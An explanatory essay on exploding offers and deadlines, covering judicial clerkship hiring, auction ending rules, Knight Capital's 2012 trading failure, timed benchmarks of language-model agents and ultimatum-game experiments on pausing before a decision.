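| Answer required | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| By the next day | 48% | 48% | 38% |
| Within a week | 64% | 61% | 56% |
| *Number of students* | *129* | *114* | *98* |

Across the three years, 24% of students had to answer the same day and 45% by the next day. About 39% had no explicit deadline. If each student had needed two full days to consult someone, the survival probability S would have been at most 0.55.

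Judges' own answers were similar. In 2004 and 2005, 34% said the shortest time they had given any candidate to answer an offer was a day or less, up from 23% in the earlier survey. The rise may only reflect differences in which judges replied.

Students had reasons besides explicit deadlines to answer quickly. Some judges made more offers than they had positions and hired whoever accepted first. Students also worried that a judge would resent a slow acceptance. In the 1999–2000 hiring season, 42% answered their first offer immediately and 71% within two days.

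Short deadlines hurt these students more by pushing them into jobs they wanted less than by making them lose offers. In that season, 73% accepted their first offer, though only 34% of first offers came from the student's first choice. Among the 67 students whose first offer came from another judge, 58% took it. Some would never have heard from their first choice, so 58% overstates how many gave up a better job. But one student in the later survey certainly did. She told a judge she couldn't accept without talking to her husband, because the job meant moving to a new city, and the judge gave her an hour. She used it to call two judges she preferred, but both were in court, so she accepted, and half an hour later her first choice offered her a position.

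This market is unusual because clerks' salaries are tightly regulated, so a judge can't offer more than a rival and has more reason to compete on speed. Also, few young lawyers want to offend a federal judge by delaying, whereas a buyer of machine parts can keep a dealer waiting without much worry. The 2004–06 figures come from four elite law schools, where about half the students responded.

Doctors training in gastroenterology faced similar pressure. *Market Culture* (Niederle and Roth, 2009) describes a period when hospitals offered them jobs two years in advance, often with very short deadlines. Avery and colleagues note in the 2007 paper that fewer of these doctors moved to a different hospital, city or state in that period. Economists studied this market, too, because it was working badly.

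### Why a bidder sets a short deadline

A short deadline can win a sale that would otherwise go to a rival, because it keeps the buyer from comparing offers. Suppose a buyer would gain 10 from a seller's offer and could spend a day checking a rival, whose terms would be worth 16 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. If the offer stays open, the buyer checks the rival and comes back 60% of the time. If the seller demands an immediate answer, leaving to check is worth only 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 on average, so the buyer accepts, and the chance of a sale rises from 60% to 100%.

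The tactic can also backfire. If the rival's good terms would be worth 30, leaving is worth 12 on average, so the buyer leaves. The chance of a sale then falls from 60% to zero, because the buyer can't return even if the rival has nothing to offer.

A seller who faces many different buyers will win some sales with exploding offers and lose others. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2016) shows that, under mild conditions, an individual seller profits from discouraging comparison, but sellers can be worse off when they all do it. Buyers end up with less suitable products and often pay more. *Exploding Offers*, by Lippman and Mamer, analyses a buyer who wants an asset from a seller with limited time to sell it. The buyer can leave an offer open until the seller's time runs out or make one that lasts only an instant. Lippman and Mamer find no simple rule for which works better and conclude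 that "almost anything can occur".

*Exploding offers*, a set of slides by Armstrong and Zhou, explains how an offer can effectively explode without a stated deadline. Suppose a dealer asks $41,500 for a machine, and coming back later costs the buyer $100 in time and trouble. A buyer who comes back has evidently found nothing better, even with that $100 added, so the dealer can raise the price to $41,600 without losing the sale. A buyer who expects this will return only if the machine is still the best choice at $41,600 plus the $100 of trouble, in which case the dealer can ask $41,700. The same reasoning applies at every price, so buyers expect to gain nothing by returning and must buy at once or not at all.

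This result depends on the seller being unable to commit to a price. An agent should therefore get a written promise to hold the price before it consults its principal. If it returns without that promise and says the principal has approved, the seller learns that the buyer wants the deal at that price and that the buyer may well pay a little more.

Some short deadlines are meant to protect the seller from price changes, not to pressure the buyer. Suppose a distributor quotes $100,000 for memory chips that would cost it $95,000 today. If chip prices rise by 1% a day, its cost will exceed the quoted price within six days. A buyer with a 30-day quotation could accept if prices rose and buy elsewhere if they fell, leaving the distributor with the loss either way. Asking for more time means asking the distributor to take that risk, and it might agree more readily if the buyer let the price follow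 a published index in the meantime.

### Deadlines aimed at a buyer who must consult

The other side thus partly chooses how long an offer stays open, and a seller may change the deadline if it learns that an agent has to consult someone. A shorter deadline might rush the principal into accepting, or lead the firm to let its agent accept more offers alone. But if the principal can't answer in time, the seller loses the sale.

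Suppose the principal takes two hours on average to approve an offer, and approval times follow the exponential distribution from the first section. The firm then waits until the deadline to accept while it looks for something better, which would take ten hours on average to find.

| Deadline | Approval arrives in time | No better offer found | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | 90% | 36% |
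| 3.6 hours | 83% | 70% | 58% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 45% | 44% |
| 24 hours | almost 100% | 9% | 9% |

The seller does best with a deadline of about 3.6 hours. If the buyer's agent could accept without consulting a human, the seller would do best to demand an immediate answer, so in this example the need to consult gives the buyer some time.

If the firm cuts its average approval time to half an hour, the seller's best deadline falls to about 1.5 hours. The firm loses fewer offers to delay, since 95% of approvals now arrive in time instead of 83%, but its chance of finding a better offer falls from 30% to 14%. A firm that answers faster may therefore prefer not to tell sellers.

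These numbers depend on the seller knowing how fast the principal replies and badly wanting to sell to this buyer. A judge with dozens of good applicants has less to lose from setting a deadline that some of them will miss.

### What binding acceptances do to match quality

Niederle and Roth tested the effect of exploding offers in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each market, students played five firms and six applicants. The firms had known qualities from one to five. The applicants had qualities from one to six, which were revealed over nine periods. Each applicant received a random score in the first, fourth and seventh periods, and the sum of the three scores determined the final ranking. When a firm hired an applicant, each earned the product of their qualities in points, worth 10 cents apiece. The best firm and the best applicant would earn 30 points each if matched, but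 a firm that hired in the first period had seen only one of the three scores.

Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules. The first allowed firms to make exploding offers and made acceptances final. The second allowed applicants to hold any offer until the end. The third allowed exploding offers but let applicants back out of an acceptance for a one-point penalty. Each group played 20 markets, and the results below come from the last five, when players had experience.

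| Rules | Markets where hiring began before the final scores | Share of the highest possible earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding offers, final acceptance | 100% | 93% |
| Open offers only | 23% | 96% |
| Exploding offers, applicants can back out | 40% | 98% |

The differences in earnings look small because even random matching would have achieved 75% of what perfect matching could. Players achieved 72% of the remaining gain when acceptances were final, 84% with open offers and 92% when applicants could back out. The 92% figure excludes a session in which one applicant never accepted an offer. With that session included, the advantage of letting applicants back out over final acceptance is less certain.

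Exploding offers with final acceptance hurt the best firm most. The applicants it hired were 16% lower in quality than with open offers, while the second-weakest firm's hires were 45% higher in quality. A weaker bidder thus has more reason to set a short deadline. One judge told Avery and colleagues in the 2001 survey that few people wanted to live in the country town where he worked, but he had found that some top students would come if he offered them the certainty of a job early.

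The losses in the experiment, where nobody had to consult anyone, came from committing before the scores were known. An agent with a wide mandate might also do this.

Niederle and Roth argue that even a few applicants who accept early can change the whole market, because other firms must then hurry to avoid losing good candidates. If many buyers used agents that accepted immediately, sellers might have more reason to set short deadlines for everyone, including buyers who still consulted a human. I think this is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

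### Asking for time and accepting with conditions

Recipients of an exploding offer can ask for more time. Robinson (1995), in *Defusing the Exploding Offer*, recommends naming a date by which they could answer and explaining why that date makes sense. A job applicant can add that an employer gains from hiring someone who chose the job freely.

If the other side refuses, Robinson suggests what he calls the "farpoint gambit", after a *Star Trek* episode in which a captain on trial must plead guilty or die. The captain says "guilty", then adds "provisionally", and the argument continues. A job applicant might accept provided that the company settles the moving expenses or arranges a meeting with the future boss. The company's negotiator often can't settle such points immediately, so the deadline passes while the two sides are still talking, and the threat loses its force.

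Robinson supports this advice with examples but no test, and he warns against using the gambit routinely. In the clerkship surveys, asking for time worked for some applicants and failed for others. One student persuaded a judge who wanted an immediate answer to wait until the end of the day, and another got an extra hour. A third asked for an hour, and the judge agreed but withdrew the offer after thirty minutes. A fourth wanted a day to consult his wife and guaranteed that he would accept, but the judge still refused. Another judge cancelled an interview because the student could not promise to accept on the spot. The surveys didn't count such requests, so these stories don't show how often asking for time succeeds.

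The evidence is better for a different reply, asking the preferred party to hurry. In the 2000 survey, 46% of judges said an applicant had asked them to move faster because of another judge's interview or deadline. About half of those judges moved faster. An agent holding a short-lived offer could likewise ask rival suppliers to hurry while its principal decides.

Conditional acceptance carries a legal risk. Under the traditional common-law rule, an acceptance that adds a condition counts as a counteroffer, which ends the original offer. If an agent replies "accepted, subject to my principal's approval", neither side is bound, and the other side may treat the reply as a refusal. Conditional acceptance also requires a counterpart who is willing to keep talking. A seller's software that recognises only an unconditional yes would let the offer lapse.

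A market's rules can give everyone the same protection without a gambit. Niederle and Roth describe a resolution, to which more than 350 American universities subscribe, that gives graduate students until April 15 to answer offers. If a university presses students to answer sooner, they may accept and still withdraw by that date. This resembles the third version of the experiment, where most firms kept making exploding offers but could no longer use them to lock applicants in.

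Buyers can also pay a deposit to keep the right to buy later. An earlier version of *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) includes such deposits among the ways a seller can discourage comparison. But a deposit may be worth paying when a principal is slow to reply. The manufacturer in the first section would gain $1,500 by buying the milling machine. If its manager takes two hours to reply on average, extending a one-hour deadline to eight hours cuts the chance of missing it from 61% to 2%. If she is sure to approve, the extra seven hours are worth about $880.

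### A company sold after a two-hour meeting

Even a principal who answers in time may deliberate very little. The best-known example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom was chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, which leased railway cars. In September 1980 he proposed that the financier Jay Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, a price Van Gorkom had worked out without consulting his board. On Thursday 18 September, Pritzker made the offer and asked for the board's answer by Sunday evening.

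The directors met on Saturday for about two hours. Van Gorkom, in effect the company's agent, explained the deal in a twenty-minute talk. The directors had no written summary and no study of the company's value, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices. They approved the sale, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement at a social event that evening, before he or any other director had read it.

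The offer was still open when the answer came, so there was no delay loss. There was probably little deliberation gain either, because the directors added little to Van Gorkom's own judgement. The court found by three votes to two that the directors had been grossly negligent, noting that they had no advance notice of the meeting's purpose and faced no emergency that justified the haste.

The directors argued that they had approved the sale on two conditions, much as Robinson would later advise job applicants to do. The company had to remain free to accept a better offer and to share its confidential information with other bidders. The court found that the agreement did not clearly secure either right. An agent that accepts with conditions must therefore make sure they appear in the contract.

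It is less clear that the shareholders lost money. The price was 48% above the last market price before the meeting, and almost 70% of the shares voted for the sale. The investment firm KKR later offered $60 a share but withdrew within hours. The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the company had been worth more than $55 a share, and the parties then settled for $23.5 million, or about 3% of the sale price.

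A principal who has only an hour can still decide well if the agent has prepared the case. Trans Union's directors lacked the contract, a valuation and time to read them. An AI agent could send the contract and a valuation with its request and update both during the talks, so the principal could spend the remaining time thinking. It should also say who set the deadline and whether anyone has asked to extend it.

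## Timed auctions and real-time markets

A judge or dealer who sets a short deadline usually hopes to gain from it. An auction's organiser sets the same time limits for every bidder and wants plenty of serious bids, so it may deliberately leave time for consultation. Advertising and share markets move too fast for a person to answer before an opportunity has gone. Of the cases below, only spectrum auctions regularly involve referral. The others show the losses that follow when people or software respond too slowly.

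### Spectrum auctions that leave time for the board

Governments auction the right to use radio frequencies, mostly to mobile phone companies. The sums are so large that a company's board normally sets a limit for its bidding team. In the format that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) introduced in the 1990s, companies bid on many licences at once in a series of rounds. After each round they see the results and have a break before the next one.

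Roth and Ockenfels note in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002) that the FCC adopted "activity rules" for its licence auctions to stop bidders from entering only near the close, which would have made earlier prices less informative. A company that bids too little in one round loses the right to bid on as many licences later. A bidding team that reached its approved limit could therefore lose some of that right while waiting for the directors to decide.

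A waiver lets a company sit out a round without losing its eligibility, and the FCC allows each bidder a small number of them. Suppose a board has approved $200 million for a licence and the price reaches $210 million. The bidding team can use a waiver, ask the directors for a higher limit and return in the next round. If the team does nothing, the FCC's software normally uses a waiver on its behalf. However, if nobody else bids, only a waiver that the team submits itself keeps the auction open, so a team waiting for an answer should not rely on the automatic kind.

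The United Kingdom's auction of third-generation (3G) mobile licences in 2000 also ran in rounds, with waivers and recess days. Thirteen companies competed for five licences over 150 rounds between 6 March and 27 April, and the winners paid about £22.5 billion. The auction averaged about four rounds per working day, so a team often had an hour or more for each decision, and its board had weeks to reconsider the bidding limit.

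Under such rules the survival probability S is close to 1 for any company whose directors can answer within a round or two. These rules make the auction slow, which is reasonable when billions of pounds are at stake but not for a small purchase such as a pallet of printer paper. There seems to be no published count of licences that companies lost because the board did not answer in time.

### Last-minute bids on eBay and Amazon

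Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran similar auctions, but eBay's closed at a fixed time, while any bid in the last ten minutes of an Amazon auction extended it until ten minutes had passed without another. Both sites let a bidder enter a maximum price and then bid on the bidder's behalf, going only as high as needed to keep the lead. This maximum is a mandate, like the reserve price set by an absent car seller.

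Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions from each site, half for computers and half for antiques, that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. They measured late bids on Amazon against when the auction would have closed without them.

| Auctions whose last bid came in the final | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, computers | 40% | about 3% |
| Five minutes, antiques | 59% | about 3% |
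| Minute, both categories | 37% | 0.4% (one auction) |
| Ten seconds, both categories | 12% | none |

Bidding late can be better when a rival raises his bid only after someone outbids him. Suppose a lamp is worth $150 to one bidder, while a rival has bid $80 and would go up to $140. If she bids $150 early, the rival raises his bid to $140, and she gains about $10. If she bids in the last few seconds, he has no time to respond, and she gains about $70. Even with a 10% chance that her bid arrives too late, she gains $63 on average.

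A principal who gives her agent a low limit and plans to raise it when necessary is in the same position as the rival. She loses the lamp to a bid she would gladly have beaten. She could have avoided this by entering $140 at the start, since the site would have bid that much only if competing bids required it.

Amazon's extension helps her only if she is ready to reply quickly. If her reply times follow the exponential pattern from the first section, 8% of her replies arrive within ten minutes when the average is two hours, and 86% do when it is five minutes. The extension rarely delays the other bidders, since only 28 of the 240 Amazon auctions ran past their scheduled end.

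Late bidders on eBay also missed auctions because they were away at the end. Roth and Ockenfels sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an auction, and a fifth replied. Of those who answered the relevant question, 86% had at least once started a bid that the site received too late. About 90% said that something had sometimes kept them away at the end. The median estimate was that each problem spoiled 10% of planned late bids. If the two problems are independent, about one in five planned late bids failed.

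Software was more reliable than people at placing late bids. eSnipe, a service that placed them automatically, reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. This is a rough comparison between the recollections of about 70 people and a company's own statistics. But a user who had set a price in advance no longer had to be at the keyboard. Some failed bids would also have been too low to win, so not every failure meant a lost purchase.

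*An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) assigned people to different ending rules in a laboratory and found that the rule alone could produce the difference between the sites. On the real sites, the difference might instead have reflected who used them. Antiques experts, for example, may have preferred eBay, where a late bid hides their interest from people who copy them. But experienced bidders bid later than novices on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they were learning each site's rules. On Yahoo, where sellers could choose between a fixed close and a five-minute extension, a student thesis that Roth and Ockenfels cite found a less clear effect of the ending rule.

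Roth and Ockenfels expect a fixed close to bring the seller less money than an extension would, because some bids get lost, provided the group of bidders is fixed and each knows what the item is worth to them. The same reasoning suggests that a seller whose bidders must consult someone should choose an extension of more than ten minutes.

### Markets faster than any reply

In Australia's wholesale electricity market, the operator decides every five minutes how much each power station should generate. A trader could perhaps reach a manager in that time, but not for all 288 intervals in a day. Generating companies therefore submit a schedule of prices and quantities beforehand, and the operator's software picks the cheapest combination that meets demand.

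An online advertising exchange holds an auction while a web page loads. It typically gives each advertiser's software about a tenth of a second to bid, which is not enough time for a person even to read the offer.

Share trading is faster still. Suppose a trading firm offers shares at £10.00, and news then makes them worth £10.02. Until the firm withdraws its offer, anyone who buys gains 2p a share, so other firms race to buy while the first one races to cancel. Buying at the outdated price is called latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a computer responds. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured such races in the shares of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies.

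Aquilina and colleagues used the messages that firms had sent to the exchange, which include the attempts that came too late. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel and so show only the winners, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A company's log of completed deals has the same gap.

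"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 stock, or roughly 500 in a trading day, in which firms compete to act first on the same trading opportunity. These races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. They most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, while a person needs around a fifth of a second to press a button when a light changes, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Even among automated traders, six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

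The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount a price can move). Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together work like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. If the London figures hold elsewhere, the total for the world's share markets would be around $5 billion a year.

Most of this value passes from the slow firm to the fast one rather than disappearing, because the shares still change hands. Other investors are harmed through prices, since a firm that expects to lose some races asks a little more when it sells and pays a little less when it buys. The Punjab suppliers who waited months for payment may have protected themselves in much the same way.

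### Limits set before the market opens

When nobody can answer in time, the principal has to decide before the offer exists. A fund manager might let a program buy up to 50,000 shares of a company, at no more than £10.05 each and in orders of no more than 2,000 shares. She might also tell it to stop for the day once it has lost £20,000. Software can check the price and size limits before each order goes out, without noticeably slowing it, but the loss limit takes effect only after bad trades have added up to £20,000 in losses.

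The manager then supervises between trades, and can review the morning's results over lunch and tighten the price limit for the afternoon. A slow reply from her no longer causes a particular purchase to fail, but it does leave a bad limit in force for longer.

American brokers must have some controls of this kind. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule Enforcement Action*, a law firm's note, describes a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access so that they don't endanger themselves or others. Knight Capital, the first firm charged under the rule, had a limit in place that did not stop its trading.

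### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the system Knight used to send share orders to the market malfunctioned while handling 212 small customer orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, it sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. These orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

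Courthouse News, quoting the SEC, reports that Knight bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it sold. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

People at Knight had a chance to prevent this. The SEC found that automatic emails had mentioned the router and identified an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts and did not act on them. A message like this is a poor substitute for a referral because the recipient may not realise it needs an answer.

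Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, recounts that once trading began, the orders continued while technicians looked for the cause. Knight had set limits on the capital it would risk, but the tool that monitored them was not connected to the system that sent the orders. The SEC also criticised the firm for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. There were about 19,000 trades for every customer order, so even a crude comparison would have revealed the problem within seconds.

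An automatic limit on orders would have stopped the system much faster than the technicians did. If the $3.5 billion built up at a steady rate, Knight was adding about $78 million a minute. At that rate, a $100 million cap would have halted the system in less than a minute and a half.

Knight lost money because its system kept making bad trades while people worked out what to do, not because a good offer lapsed while it waited for a decision. An agent that refers an offer to a human normally holds back until the answer comes, whereas Knight's system carried on by default. A delay that makes such an agent miss a bargain can therefore cause a very large loss in a system like Knight's.

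Automatic stops also cost money when a false alarm halts good trades. If a program earns $1 million in a trading day of six and a half hours, a false alarm that stops it for an hour every month costs about $1.8 million a year. The alarm would still pay for itself if it prevented one loss the size of Knight's every 250 years. One disaster isn't enough to estimate how often such losses occur, and most software agents handle far smaller sums. But the calculation shows why a firm may accept many false alarms to avoid one runaway system.

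### Batch auctions

Exchanges could also remove the reward for being a few millionths of a second faster. In 2015 Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carries out all trades at a single price that balances supply and demand.

In the earlier example, a firm offers shares at £10.00 when they have just become worth £10.02. In a continuous market, the first buyer to arrive gets them for £10.00. In a batch auction, every buyer who has seen the news within the same interval competes for them. A bid of £10.01 beats one of £10.00, so competition pushes the price towards £10.02 and leaves little to gain from speed. The seller will also usually have had time to withdraw the offer. A lead of 10 microseconds helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which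 happens about once in 10,000 times.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate latency arbitrage would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%. They derived this figure from races in the existing market, so it might not account for how traders would respond to the new designs.

An interval of a tenth of a second is still far too short to consult anyone. A day would be long enough, but prices would be out of date for most of it, which matters much more for shares than for office furniture. A buyer of desks can invite quotations until noon on Friday and open them together, as in a sealed tender. A supplier whose software answers in one second then has no advantage over one whose manager takes two days. This works less well if the buyer needs the desks on Wednesday, or if suppliers won't hold their prices for a week.

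### Language models that think for too long

Language models are themselves slow by the standards of these markets. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much that matters when the models trade. The researchers replayed one day of Nvidia and Amazon share prices and gave each model $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices was wide enough, the model had to decide whether to trade. The simulated exchange gave better prices to models that answered sooner.

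The models had 7 or 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Larger models tend to make better decisions but take longer. Kang and colleagues could speed up a model by storing its parameters less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

| Model | Response time | Profit or loss over the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, 16 bits | 1.30 s | +17.2% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 0.80 s | +23.1% |
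| 14 billion, 8 bits with 20% of layers at 4 | 0.71 s | +26.5% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits with 40% of layers at 4 | 0.62 s | +12.9% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 0.62 s | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 0.39 s | −12.9% |

Compressing the larger model to make it faster helped until the compression began to worsen its decisions. The smaller model was faster but lost money, and it lost more when it became faster still. When both models took 0.62 seconds, the larger one made a profit and the smaller one made a loss, so the difference must come from the quality of their decisions.

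The result depends on how steeply the simulated exchange penalised delay, which Kang and colleagues chose. A profit of 27% in a day also suggests that the simulation is far from a real market, and the test covered only two stocks on one day. In a real race like those in London, even the fastest of these models would be tens of thousands of times too slow. In the same researchers' other test, the fighting game *Street Fighter*, a model with only 3 billion parameters did best, but an even smaller and faster one did badly there too.

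Time pressure hurts newer models' performance much more than task difficulty does. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 50 games and web tasks that kept changing while the model worked. In one task, the agent had to win a live auction without paying more than $3,600. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed at most 44% of the tasks in any one run, and 36% of the tasks in all three of its runs.

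Tang and colleagues also tested some models with the clock stopped during reasoning. Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, completed 70% of tasks with the clock stopped and 14% with it running. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 58% with the clock stopped, but lowered it from 16% to 8% in real time. In a board game that allowed ten seconds per move, one model spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates before its first move and ran out of time.

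Handing such tasks to a person would not always have helped. Twenty-seven people tried the same tasks and did much better than the models in games, but they completed only 7% of the web tasks, against 52% for Astra. They could read the instructions beforehand but had to operate unfamiliar pages under time pressure. A principal who must take over a half-finished purchase may have similar difficulty, though one who only has to approve a price has an easier job.

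*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) isolates the effect of delay by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the speed of the clock. The tasks were 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra passed 9% at normal speed, 17% when the game ran four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower and 75% when the game paused until it responded. These are games rather than negotiations, so the pass rates don't predict how many deals a slow negotiator would lose.

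When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to write and run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. Astra wrote a small program that found the moving keys and clicked them within a fifth of a second. The slow model set the rule in advance and left the quick reactions to a simpler program, as a fund manager does when she sets limits for a trading program. The method works less well when a program can't easily recognise what matters, as with an unusual clause in a contract.

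Delay can also do harm when no offer lapses, because an outdated decision stays in force. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, give the example of a call centre that must pause its recorder while a customer reads out a card number. Suppose the right decision changes every T seconds on average, and a system always responds correctly but L seconds after each change. If L is shorter than every gap between changes, the system's decision is out of date for a fraction L/T of the time. A model that takes 4 seconds to respond when the right answer changes every 20 seconds is therefore wrong a fifth of the time. A price limit that should change every ten hours is also wrong a fifth of the time if the manager takes two hours to revise it.

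In Lin and Wang's tests, Astra chose correctly 99.9% of the time, ignoring delay, but its correct decisions were in force only 49.5% of the time. Jev, a much faster commercial model, chose correctly only 62% of the time, yet its correct decisions were in force 58.5% of the time. The best result, 69.5%, came from a pair in which a fast model answered at once and Astra corrected it later. The situations were artificial, and new information arrived every half-second to eight seconds. Astra's delay would hardly have mattered if updates had come every hour.

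*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) similarly found that an agent combining quick reactions with longer planning did better than agents limited to one or the other as tasks became harder and time shorter. In a negotiation, a fast agent might keep the other side talking while a slower one examines the terms. But a correction is of little use if it comes after the fast agent has signed a binding contract.

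Training may reduce the delay as well. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes a method that trains agents in real time, starting in slow environments and gradually raising the speed, so that they learn how long they can think. An agent with that skill could also better judge whether an offer will last until its principal can answer.

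## What a pause or an absent principal does in bargaining experiments

The language models in the timed tests made better decisions when the clock stopped while they reasoned. Many bargaining experiments also let negotiators think without risk, because no rival can take the offer in the meantime. None of the experiments below sends an offer to a principal and waits for the answer, so they don't measure how many deals are lost to referral. They are better evidence of what consultation might gain. Referral could improve a deal because someone thinks about the offer for longer. Separately, it could make an agent harder to pressure because the agent can't agree alone, though a fast reply can weaken this effect.

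### Ten minutes before saying no

The simplest test of a pause uses the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum such as €10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the suggested amount, and otherwise both get nothing. Responders usually refuse offers as low as €1, although someone who cared only about money would accept.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students at Maastricht University play the game once, in pairs. Everyone also filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and answered the questionnaire afterwards. The others answered it after seeing the offer but before deciding.

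| Offer out of €10 | Accepted at once | Accepted after about ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

For higher offers, the pause made no significant difference. The type of questionnaire didn't matter either, whether students answered trivial questions, solved puzzles or gave their views on social justice. Each version of the game had only 42 responders, and few received a low offer. The difference for €2 offers is very large but barely significant at the 5% level, so the true effect could be much smaller.

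All the players knew the order of events beforehand, and proposers made somewhat lower offers when a pause was coming. This made sense, because with the pause an offer of €1 or €2 earned the proposer about €6 on average, including refusals. Without it, an offer of €2 earned only €1.28, and proposers did best with an equal split, which can earn them at most €5. A seller who knows that a calm manager will consider every price might likewise ask for more.

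In the earlier examples, a principal's judgement was valuable because she refused bad offers, but here a pause helps because the responder accepts a poor offer that is still better than nothing. Accepting is clearly a gain if the two never meet again. A buyer who deals with the same supplier every year might do better to refuse, so that the supplier makes a fairer offer next time.

A long reply time doesn't guarantee such a pause, because most of that time may pass before the principal opens the message. The Maastricht students saw the offer first and then spent ten minutes on something else.

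### A day to reconsider

A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people for an online ultimatum game in which the proposer could offer only an equal split or 2 out of 10. After answering, each responder read on the website that she could change her decision later, and received an email 24 hours afterwards. The proposer learned only the final answer.

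Some pairs played for €10 in cash, and others for ten lottery tickets, each worth €1 on average, with prizes of €500. The researchers used the lottery to make the stakes feel high without paying everyone a large sum.

| Responses to an offer of 2 out of 10 | Cash | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responders | 94 | 112 |
| Refused at first | 42.6% | 27.7% |
| Refused a day later | 39.4% | 20.5% |
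| Changed from refusal to acceptance | 9 people | 11 people |
| Changed from acceptance to refusal | 6 people | 3 people |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high. Nine of the eleven people who switched to accepting in the lottery said something like two tickets are better than none. But the net change was only eight people in the lottery and three in the cash version. The lottery result is significant in the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test gives about 0.057. The difference between the cash and lottery results could easily be due to chance.

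For an offer of €2 in cash, a ten-minute delay raised acceptance from 16% to 75% in Maastricht, while a whole day raised it only from 57% to 61% online. The online effect may be smaller because the responders had already refused and had to reverse themselves. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to do this, which would hide part of the effect. A principal who receives a referral hasn't yet refused anything, so she is more like the Maastricht students in this respect. But the online experiment has far more low offers, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is as large as it appeared in Maastricht.

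Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) found that responders refused about 60% of offers under time pressure, compared with about 20% when they had more time. The difference disappeared when people played repeatedly, so a purchasing manager who sees low offers every day may gain little from a pause.

About 7% of the online responders who had received the unequal offer never returned to make a final decision, so the researchers counted their first answer as final. A principal who ignores a referral has given no first answer, so the offer lapses unless the agent has instructions for that case.

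These experiments all gave the same person more time, whereas a referral brings in someone else, who may be calmer because she took no part in the talks but may also know less about the other side. Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) found that groups were more willing than individuals to accept unequal offers, which suggests that involving other people can prevent angry refusals. But those groups decided together, while a manager reviews an agent's work. In the online experiment, only one of the people who changed their minds had discussed the game with anyone during the wait, and that person said it had made no difference.

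### Agreements made in a hurry

Time pressure often leads to more agreements in ordinary negotiations, although we would expect fewer if pauses lead people to accept more offers. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), a meta-analysis, found that high time pressure made negotiators concede more, cooperate more and reach agreement more often.

The two results are compatible because the responder in an ultimatum game can only accept or refuse an offer, not make a counteroffer. Negotiators can both move towards the middle, and a deadline gives them a reason to do so. Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that time pressure affected negotiators' strategy more when the deadline was close or the negotiation was simple, and less when the other side was tough and inflexible.

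Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, varied how long negotiators had to reach a deal. A short time limit led to impasses and poor outcomes only when the negotiators took an individualistic approach.

Even when hurrying leads to more deals, the deals can be worse. Suppose a manufacturer and a machine dealer must still settle the delivery and payment dates. The manufacturer gains $600 from early delivery and $200 from late payment. The dealer gains $200 from late delivery and $600 from immediate payment. If they meet halfway on both dates, each gains $400, but if they agree on early delivery and immediate payment, each gains $600.

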